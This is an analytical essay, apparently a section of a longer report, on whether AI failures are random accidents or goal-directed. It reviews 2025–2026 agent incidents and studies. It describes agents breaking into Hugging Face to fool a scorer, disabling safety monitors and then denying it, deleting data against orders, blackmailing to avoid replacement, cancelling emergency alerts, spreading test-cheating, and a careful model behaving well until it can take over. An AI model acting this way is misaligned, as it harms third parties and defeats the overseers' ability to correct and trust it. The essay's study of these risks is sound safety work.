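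*CLASHarness* (2026) bears on a question the paper explicitly left open, whether errors within a single attempt tend to occur together. It tested 15 models on computer tasks in which several agents can get in one another's way. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the individual checks. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed every check on about 14% of the tasks, but it did so on 29%, so its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks than independence would predict. All 15 models showed the same pattern, and for the strongest models it remained on easy and intermediate tasks after adjusting for difficulty.

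Even a model that gives steady answers can be incoherent. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) asked models for estimates about census areas and about the smaller areas inside them, which should add up. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, the mismatch in single runs was 12% to 19%. Averaging many answers did not remove it, and none of the study's simulations of a coherent model with the same amount of random noise produced one as large. Under error-incoherence, much of this mismatch would count as bias, although no goal lies behind it.

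### Everyday failures and rare ones

These studies suggest that when a current model fails at a long task in ordinary work, a second attempt will quite often succeed or fail differently. The failure usually looks more like confusion or inability than pursuit of an unwanted aim. People can catch many such failures by running a task several times and comparing the results.

Errors that vary from copy to copy are less likely to produce a common-cause failure. But this inconsistency gives no protection against a global accident caused by a process that spreads by itself, because such a process needs to start only once. If each run of an AI system had a one-in-a-million chance of releasing one, ten million independent runs would make at least one release almost certain, even if the other runs went wrong in different ways or not at all.

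Inconsistency gives some protection against a goal-directed catastrophe if each session starts afresh. Suppose a model takes up a harmful aim in 1% of its sessions, at random. The chance that it does so in ten separate sessions in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But the chance may remain close to 1% if the first session leaves a written plan that later sessions follow, or if a single session lasts long enough to achieve the aim.

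Extinction risk depends on how many failures are goal-directed and how far they go, and the share of failures that are goal-directed measures neither. Suppose one system fails 1,000 times a year and another fails 20 times, and ten of each system's failures are goal-directed. The share is 1% for the first system and 50% for the second, but both pursue unwanted goals equally often. If developers removed most of the careless errors and no goal-directed ones, the share would rise but the danger from goal pursuit would stay the same. Removing only the goal-directed failures could sharply reduce the danger but would barely change the first system's total.

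Thirty attempts per question are also far too few to reveal something rare. If a model did something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, 30 runs would have a 99.7% chance of missing it. Asking thousands of different questions makes up for this only if some of them resemble the situation in which the model would behave dangerously. Exam questions and software repairs with known answers give a model no chance to take control of anything. A program that passed its tests by exploiting a flaw in them would also be scored as correct, so it would add nothing to the measured error.

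Error-incoherence also leaves out what models do when they succeed. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five attempts at 15 of the coding tasks, which it could hardly have done without working toward the same result each time. Under the behavioural definition of a goal, current models can already pursue one throughout a demanding task. Researchers have to examine the models' behaviour to find out whether they ever pursue a goal that nobody gave them.

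## What recent experiments and incidents with AI agents show

AI agents sometimes knowingly do things that their users do not want. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of these, the agent both exceeded its task and showed some deception. But agents have also caused serious damage that did not serve any goal they had. To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask whether the agent aimed at the harm and whether it would have found another way to cause it if blocked.

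### Deleted data

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it erased the project's live database, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked after a query came back empty. It also told him that the data could not be recovered, but he was able to recover it.

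The loss of the database looks like an accident. It did nothing to help the agent finish the application, so it was neither the agent's goal nor a step toward it. Nobody tested whether the agent would have looked for another way to destroy the records if the command had been blocked, but it would have had no reason to. The agent's false statement about recovery made the damage sound worse than it was, so it is weak evidence of a cover-up. But Lemkin also complained that the agent had earlier hidden bugs by inventing data, which is closer to reward hacking.

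A similar deletion can instead be a step toward an agent's goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. It had nothing to gain from the other team's loss, but if somebody had locked that file, it might well have deleted another one.

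Sometimes an agent's action leads to harm when a person acts on it. According to *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list of agent failures by the software vendor Oso, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a question from a company forum. The agent posted its answer there without approval, a second employee acted on it, and a data breach followed. The agent exceeded its permission, but nothing suggests that it was trying to cause a breach.

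### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness, without help from the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened between 7 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained private database records and repositories.

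ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its exercises have no solution of the intended kind, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these. Within hours they had worked out the codes that counted as proof of success, and submitting them would have earned full marks. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI did not run, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

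METR had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive they found.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
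| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

The agents' behaviour was goal-directed by both tests. They set out to break in as a means to a passing score, and they knew they had no permission. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." When Hugging Face's defences blocked some of them, they looked for other ways in.

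But the agents' goal was narrow. In the evidence that METR describes, they wanted to pass their exercises and help one another do so, and they had no particular interest in harming Hugging Face. One of the attack's main organisers hoped that Hugging Face's computers might control the exercises, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no sign of this. After Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July, some simply waited, and one told the others that its line of work was over. Others went back to breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

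Two thirds of the sampled attackers sought infrastructure or credentials that might be useful later, much as Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence would predict. But some agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked doing so, to gather information for the rest. One that still had a very large budget concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This is evidence against the idea that such agents have an instinct to survive, but it is consistent with Bostrom's view that survival is only a means, because an agent whose goal is the group's success has little reason to preserve one copy.

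Some agents also showed restraint. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another could have deleted or rebooted Hugging Face's machines but refrained, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did. One justified continuing by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

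Even this episode included an accident. On 4 July, before the exercises began, OpenAI's agents sent so much traffic to an internal service that it went down. The agents relied on that service, so they had no reason to take it down deliberately.

METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. Most were extremely long, and the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. They found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer, but could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for setting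 such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

### Over-persistence or evasion

OpenAI had already noticed during ordinary work that a model's persistence can be dangerous. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to work alone for long periods. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its user had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on and published them. The model disobeyed its user, though it may only have chosen the wrong one of two conflicting instructions.

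Two cases from October 2026 are harder to interpret. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that a GPT-6.1 Sol agent had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. While repairing a testing system, it took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent that was copying code from another project removed its own monitor and then told the programmer it had not.

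According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards before treating routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pursued the task too stubbornly. It also said it had no satisfying explanation and was developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

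The question about blocking suggests how to run such a test. OpenAI could give the GPT-6.1 Sol agent the same repair without the order about messages. An agent that had read the order too broadly would leave the alerts on, while one that wanted to avoid attention would find another excuse to silence them. For the GPT-6 Astra agent, the programmer could put the monitor back and see whether it disappeared again. The agent's false denial is a reason for suspicion, but one denial is not enough to rule out an ordinary error about its own work.

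People can disagree about a model's motives even when they have the whole transcript. In a case discussed under *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a model was asked for the time hundreds of times and eventually began writing its own commands, including one to delete the other party's security keys. OpenAI thought this looked like extreme confusion, while a commenter thought the model was trying to make the questions stop. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by offering the model a harmless way to end the conversation.

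Agents' persistence despite restrictions is unlikely to be specific to one model, since Anthropic's agents have misbehaved in similar ways to OpenAI's. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies from supposedly secure test environments. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

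### Blackmail in an invented company

None of these agents set out to hurt a person. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models would deliberately hurt people if it served their goals. They gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model had a harmless business goal and read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon. Other emails showed that the executive was having an affair.

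Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models almost never behaved this way when they faced no replacement and no conflict with the firm's plans. Explicit instructions against it made blackmail less common but did not stop it. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and most of the models cancelled the emergency alert in at least some runs.

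The blackmail was clearly aimed at the victim. The models' written reasoning often presented it as the best way to avoid replacement, so the harm was a step toward a goal. Of these cases, this one also comes closest to fitting the argument for goal-directed catastrophe, because the models acted to protect themselves without being instructed to.

Critics usually object that the scenario was contrived. The researchers gave the model damaging information, left it few other options, and set a deadline of a few hours. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might match the scenario to a familiar plot and produce the expected ending. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the situations were artificial, and they knew of no similar case in real use.

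One result partly answers the objection that the models were only playing along with their testers. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. If it had only been playing along, it should have blackmailed more often when it thought it was being tested. However, what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour. The Hugging Face attack answers the objection better, because the company was real and the agents had a great deal of freedom. But it supports a weaker conclusion, since those agents accepted harm to a company's security and never faced a choice about somebody's life. The 96% figure therefore describes how two old models behaved in one staged scenario, and is very weak evidence of how often agents would harm people in ordinary use.

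### Cheating that spreads between agents

More than 90% of the agents that had been on the OpenAI message board for several hours when the attack began soon joined in. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. They could either report the fault or cheat, which was the only way to pass but was forbidden by their instructions.

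In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in a shared record as accepted work. Cheating could therefore spread through a group even if it is rare at first. In a team of 16 agents that each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheated would be 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. If the system accepted that cheat and displayed it to the team, most of the others would probably cheat too.

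An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that any cheat, accepted or not, shows them a method that works. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The agents' cheating looks more like a response to circumstances than a lasting aim, because it did not last long. Within one conversation, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

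Copies of a model whose errors vary at random are less likely to fail all at once, but Vaid's experiments suggest that copies can become alike after they start if they read one another's work. But every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Nobody knows how often real teams of agents start cheating on their own.

### Harm that no agent takes responsibility for

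A team can also do harm without any member breaking a rule. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams that ran on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and to cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least

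(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to decide how much safety to give up.

Teams of one manager and eight programmers often sacrificed more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest, at 3 points, when the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation.

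Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to repair it when they saw it would miss patients. On average across the models, single agents outperformed teams by 24 points. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The same explanation worked less well for the recommender. The study covered only Claude models.

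In the task's description, a missed case of sepsis was fatal, so a program like this could kill people in a real hospital, though no agent would be aiming at their deaths. Giving one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole program, along with a written safety specification, closed most of the gap, and the other agents did not work around it. The lack of lethal intent and the lack of resistance both point to an accident. This kind of accident is hard for developers to deal with because every agent may pass its own safety tests and do roughly what its instructions ask, much as the parts of Perrow's complex systems can each work while the whole fails.

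### How often current agents cheat

The newest measurements of cheating come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It puts 20 models through 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The deleted 9,100-megabyte file came from one of these scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

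A low rate can still mean many incidents. A company that ran a million tasks like these with a model that cheats 0.8% of the time should expect about 8,000 cases of cheating. The average can also hide whether failures are consistent or scattered. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in one of every 25 runs of each scenario. The first would fail consistently, as a goal-directed system does, while the second would be closer to the hot mess that Hägele and colleagues describe.

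Comparisons over time are encouraging but not conclusive. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it. The tasks differed from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of results don't show a trend. OpenAI compared two of its own models on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, and GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the agent that removed its monitor in October was running on GPT-6 Astra.

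### Early danger or engineering failure

These cases can be read as early signs of goal-directed danger. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that OpenAI trained its long-running model not to give up, and that the model applied this even at the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it was meant to stay in. Agents looked for ways round obstacles, collected credentials in case they became useful, and carried on although they knew that people would object. A more capable agent with the same habits could do more damage. InternetUA also reports an August 2026 Anthropic study, which found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If that is typical, cheating on tests is unlikely to remain a small problem.

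The other reading is that these results came from faulty engineering. OpenAI gave agents impossible exercises, trained its main model to be extremely persistent, and failed to keep the agents apart. Vaid's agents could pass only by cheating, and Lynch and colleagues' models had few options besides accepting defeat or doing harm. On this view, developers need better tasks, clearer instructions and stronger isolation, and have no reason to suspect that the agents want anything beyond finishing the task. The large differences between models fit this reading, since some developers have evidently made cheating rare.

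The two readings are largely compatible. Training that produces a system with the wrong goal is an engineering failure, and it is also the first step in the argument for goal-directed catastrophe. Engineers can repair a known fault in an exercise, but a capable agent with a long and difficult job will always meet some restriction that its developers did not plan for. The evidence so far supports a position between the two readings. Current agents pursue local goals very persistently, sometimes in ways that harm other people, but nobody has found one with a lasting aim against humanity. Most tests end when the task does, so nobody has looked very hard for such an aim.

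Two kinds of evidence would help distinguish the readings. If developers fixed the impossible exercises and the same models still sought credentials and hidden channels in ordinary work, faulty exercises could not fully explain the behavior. It would also help to know whether an agent returns to an unwanted goal in a new task without notes or messages from the old one. Vaid's results suggest that cheating mostly fades under those conditions, but they cover only one minor kind of misbehavior in one kind of work.

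The most important evidence would show how much harm an agent accepts to reach its goal, the question Thorstad raised about instrumental convergence. Researchers could offer the same shortcut many times while making it steadily worse for other people, from a ruined file to a danger to life. Agents' persistence would be alarming if they took the shortcut almost as often at every level of harm, but only a serious nuisance if they stopped as soon as anyone could be badly hurt. Agents at Hugging Face refused to delete machines or deceive a researcher, which suggests a limit of some kind. Some older models cancelled emergency alerts, which suggests they had none in that setting.

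The cause of the behaviour also matters. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated, including what motives drove the agents and how training produced those motives. Investigating the July attack this way would require experiments on the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. METR could not run any because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it to research.

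## Whether safeguards and experience work against each pathway

Investigations like the one METR proposed have made aircraft, bridges and factories much safer over the past century. This is one reason to think that people can manage AI accidents more easily than AI systems with harmful goals. Another is that in an accident, nothing is trying to get past the safeguards. Small accidents also usually happen before large ones, and engineers can learn from each of them. The argument is a good one for ordinary machines, but it depends on conditions that AI systems may not meet.

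### Bad luck and an opponent

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) illustrates the difference an opponent makes, using cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages by which computers on a network identify one another. Although a protocol may consist of only two to five messages, researchers routinely found bugs in well-known protocols years after their publication. The paper attributes this to the presence of a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will. The designer in effect has to program a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

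Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts "Satan's computer" with "Murphy's computer", on which a program only has to survive random errors. If Murphy's computer works correctly a million times, it will probably work the next time too. A million correct runs are much weaker evidence about Satan's computer, because the opponent may be saving an input that nobody has tried.

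Suppose that a laboratory has three safeguards against releasing a dangerous organism, and that each one fails once in every hundred times the laboratory needs it. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or once in a million times. Now suppose that once in a thousand times, a power cut disables all of them. The total becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001,

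which is about a thousand times higher. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same quality would hardly help. Independent failures would become a hundred times rarer, but the total would fall by only about 0.1%, because the power cut would disable the new safeguard as well.

An AI agent that wanted the organism released would try to defeat the three safeguards itself, rather than wait for a coincidence or a power cut to disable them. Suppose that one in a hundred of the tricks it could try gets past any given safeguard. Finding a single trick that beats all three would take about a million attempts. But if the agent can work on one safeguard at a time and keep the access it gains, it needs only about a hundred attempts for each, or 300 in total.

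This assumes that failed attempts cost the agent nothing. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of alerting people who then stop the agent, its chance of beating one safeguard before anyone catches it is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.50,

and its chance of beating all three is about 13%. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of raising the alarm, the agent's chance of success drops to about 1 in 1,300. Safeguards can therefore work against an opponent, but much depends on whether people notice the failed attempts and do something about them.

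Ordinary carelessness also helps opponents. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson surveyed failures in retail banking systems and found that most frauds came from errors in how banks had set up and managed their systems, rather than from codebreaking or other technical attacks. Preventing such errors reduces the danger from both pathways, although an opponent will keep looking for those that remain.

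### Safeguards that share a flaw

Now suppose the laboratory's safeguards are themselves AI systems. One copy of a model operates the valves, another checks every command, and a third decides whether to shut the laboratory down. A strange sensor reading that misleads the first copy may well mislead the others, so the chance of a common-cause failure could be much higher than the chance of a power cut. Using models from different companies would only partly solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

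OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. Models can monitor far more activity than people can, but one that shares an agent's training may miss the same problems the agent does.

Systems that use different models can still depend on the same ordinary software. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw that OpenAI found in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on many systems that had little else in common. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version at the time.

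Accidents are thus not as much easier to guard against when the safeguards share flaws, because the one-in-a-million calculation no longer applies. They still keep part of that advantage, because a repair usually lasts. A backup generator would keep the laboratory's sensors running through later power cuts, whereas a goal-directed AI could look for another way to disable them. The laboratory could also fit a mechanical valve that closes when the pressure drops, which would not depend on any model's judgement.

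A shared flaw is worse if the copies have a harmful aim in common. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers whether a system that usually answers correctly could still be dangerous because of its few errors. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.) If the system is scheming, its errors could add up to a coordinated plan, so the paper assumes that every error has the worst possible result. A model that was wrong once in a thousand answers would make a thousand errors in a million. If those errors were random, most might do little harm, but a scheming model would make them where they helped it most.

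### Learning from accidents

Commercial aviation is probably the best example of an industry that learned from its accidents. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

Much of this learning depended on sharing information. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential system, run by NASA, for crews from any airline to report such mistakes.

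Even in aviation, people do not always act on a warning in time. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after an automatic system repeatedly pushed its nose down, and regulators let the model keep flying. A second crashed for much the same reason less than five months later.

AI companies share some advantages with airlines, since their systems run very often, fail often and leave detailed records. For example, OpenAI paused access to its long-running model in 2026 when it found failures that earlier tests had missed, and then used those failures to build new tests. Secrecy could undo these advantages. Anderson thought designers of cryptographic systems learned too little because their main customers, government agencies, hid their mistakes. OpenAI has been more open than those agencies, at least since the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reported that, by late October, OpenAI had informed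 more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Unlike a faulty valve, the systems themselves also learn from failures, and sometimes they learn the wrong lesson. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent exploited a vulnerability to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got full credit.

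#### Disasters without smaller versions

In many kinds of disaster, events that kill ten times as many people are very roughly ten times as rare. If AI accidents followed this pattern up to extinction, there would be about eight million accidents that killed at least a thousand people for every one that killed all eight billion. People would have plenty of time to learn from the smaller accidents.

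But the pattern can break down when failures spread. A single update that connected more systems could raise R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, from 0.9 to 1.1. Engineers would have seen mostly small accidents before the update, but the next one might keep growing. A mirror bacterium might give even less warning, since the first one to thrive outdoors could cause the disaster.

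A long period without a disaster is also weak evidence that the risk is low. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If the risk of nuclear war were p in every year, the chance of such a long peace would be

(1 − p)⁸¹,

which is still 5% when p is about 3.6%. The record alone therefore cannot rule out a yearly risk that would make nuclear war more likely than not within 20 years. Near misses provide some more information, as the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did. For extinction, the problem is more basic, since anyone who checks the record will find that it has not happened.

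### Would a harmful system wait?

As MIRI argues, a system that cannot yet take over has reason to behave well whatever its goals. A dangerous system that waits until it can take over might therefore give no warning.

Suppose that, before any testing, a new model has a 90% chance of being harmless, a 9% chance of having a harmful aim and being careless about it, and a 1% chance of having a harmful aim and being careful. A test catches the careless kind 90% of the time and never catches the careful kind. After one clean test, the chance that the model is harmful falls from 10% to about 2%, which is a great improvement. But however many more tests it passes, the chance never falls below

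0.01 / (0.90 + 0.01) ≈ 1.1%.

To do better, developers would need a different kind of test, such as one that could detect the aim inside the model. They already read models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but that reasoning is unreliable evidence. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in that reasoning.

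Waiting is difficult, though, because the system would need an aim that lasted from one session to the next and would have to judge correctly when it was strong enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face misjudged their situation and spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI never ran. If thousands of copies were waiting and their estimates varied, the most overconfident one would act first and might well fail, which would warn people about the others. There would be no such warning if the copies all made the same estimate or could agree on a time to act.

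Those agents also had little reason to be patient, because they could get a passing score immediately. Their conduct is good evidence that systems with short-term goals will reveal themselves early, but much weaker evidence about a system with a goal it could achieve only by controlling the world. Developers could also lose the early warnings by training models until the visible misbehaviour stops, if this removes the careless systems and leaves the careful ones.

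### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI had warnings before the attack in July. According to Axios, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. They decided the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

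OpenAI acted much more forcefully after the attack. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which models used tools. It estimated that the new monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. The company expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert was false.

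On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training task found a gap in a filter that should have kept it off the live internet, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

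These pauses are good evidence that an AI company will sometimes stop expensive work because of a warning. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had broken into another company's computers, and the improvements it announced in August did not close the gap that an agent found in September. In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that an outside pilot review earlier in the year had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since repaired those that affected its working safeguards.

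The pauses were also short and voluntary, and did not bind other developers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, and that neither company was stopping development. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected to pause again as new problems appeared. But President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. A warning that called for a pause of several years would meet much more resistance than one that called for two weeks.

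People's actions in 2026 are also weak evidence of how they would respond to a system that behaved well while it waited, because nothing would prompt them to pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, with or without a warning. OpenAI hopes that these documents will eventually become full safety cases, but acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

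### Could safety work make the eventual failure worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that successful safety work could itself be dangerous. They compare it to giving chalk to a rock climber who is four feet above the ground and certain to fall. The chalk would improve her grip and help her climb higher, so she could die from the fall instead of breaking a few bones. They think safety measures may similarly postpone the first serious AI failure until the systems are more powerful.

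The argument has four premises:

- A safety failure will certainly occur.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at that first failure.
- We should not do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

Cappelen and colleagues define a "failure" as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. If each year of delay doubled the damage from such a failure, a measure that postponed it by three years would make it eight times as bad.

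The claim that failure is certain is the easiest to doubt. A constant yearly risk of 10% makes failure certain in the long run, but if the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people, rules and switches, which limits how reliable it can become. They add that safety requires precision while destruction does not, much as hitting a bullseye is harder than hitting the wall. This shows that the risk will probably never reach zero, but a very low risk may be enough. At a constant 0.1% a year, there would be an even chance of going almost 700 years without a failure.

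The second premise also has a limit if the concern is extinction. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues concede that once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher does not make the fall worse. They doubt that AI has such a limit, because a powerful system might do worse things than kill everyone. But the number of people it can kill is limited. Once a failure would cause extinction, postponing it gives people more years to live and perhaps to find a remedy. So the argument applies mainly while failures are still survivable.

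Another reply is that people learn from failures, so the whole series matters, not only the first one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse, and that there is a limit to how fast people and institutions can apply lessons. This answer seems hasty, because a climber who learns from one fall may not repeat the mistake. Cappelen and colleagues also admit that they have no decisive argument against the possibility that a bad first failure would end all climbing for good.

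The argument is weaker against measures that limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues consider handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber go higher but also let her slow her fall, and they accept that these might be a great idea. They also exempt aircraft maintenance checklists, because these do not obviously make aircraft more dangerous over time.

OpenAI's pauses give some support to the premise that safety measures let systems become more powerful. The company kept its largest training run on hold while it tested its safeguards, so the run depended on better safeguards. However, the premise also requires that development would be slower without them. In June, OpenAI's safeguards were much weaker, and staff still let the evaluation continue after an alert. A company racing its competitors may keep developing more powerful systems even without safety measures.

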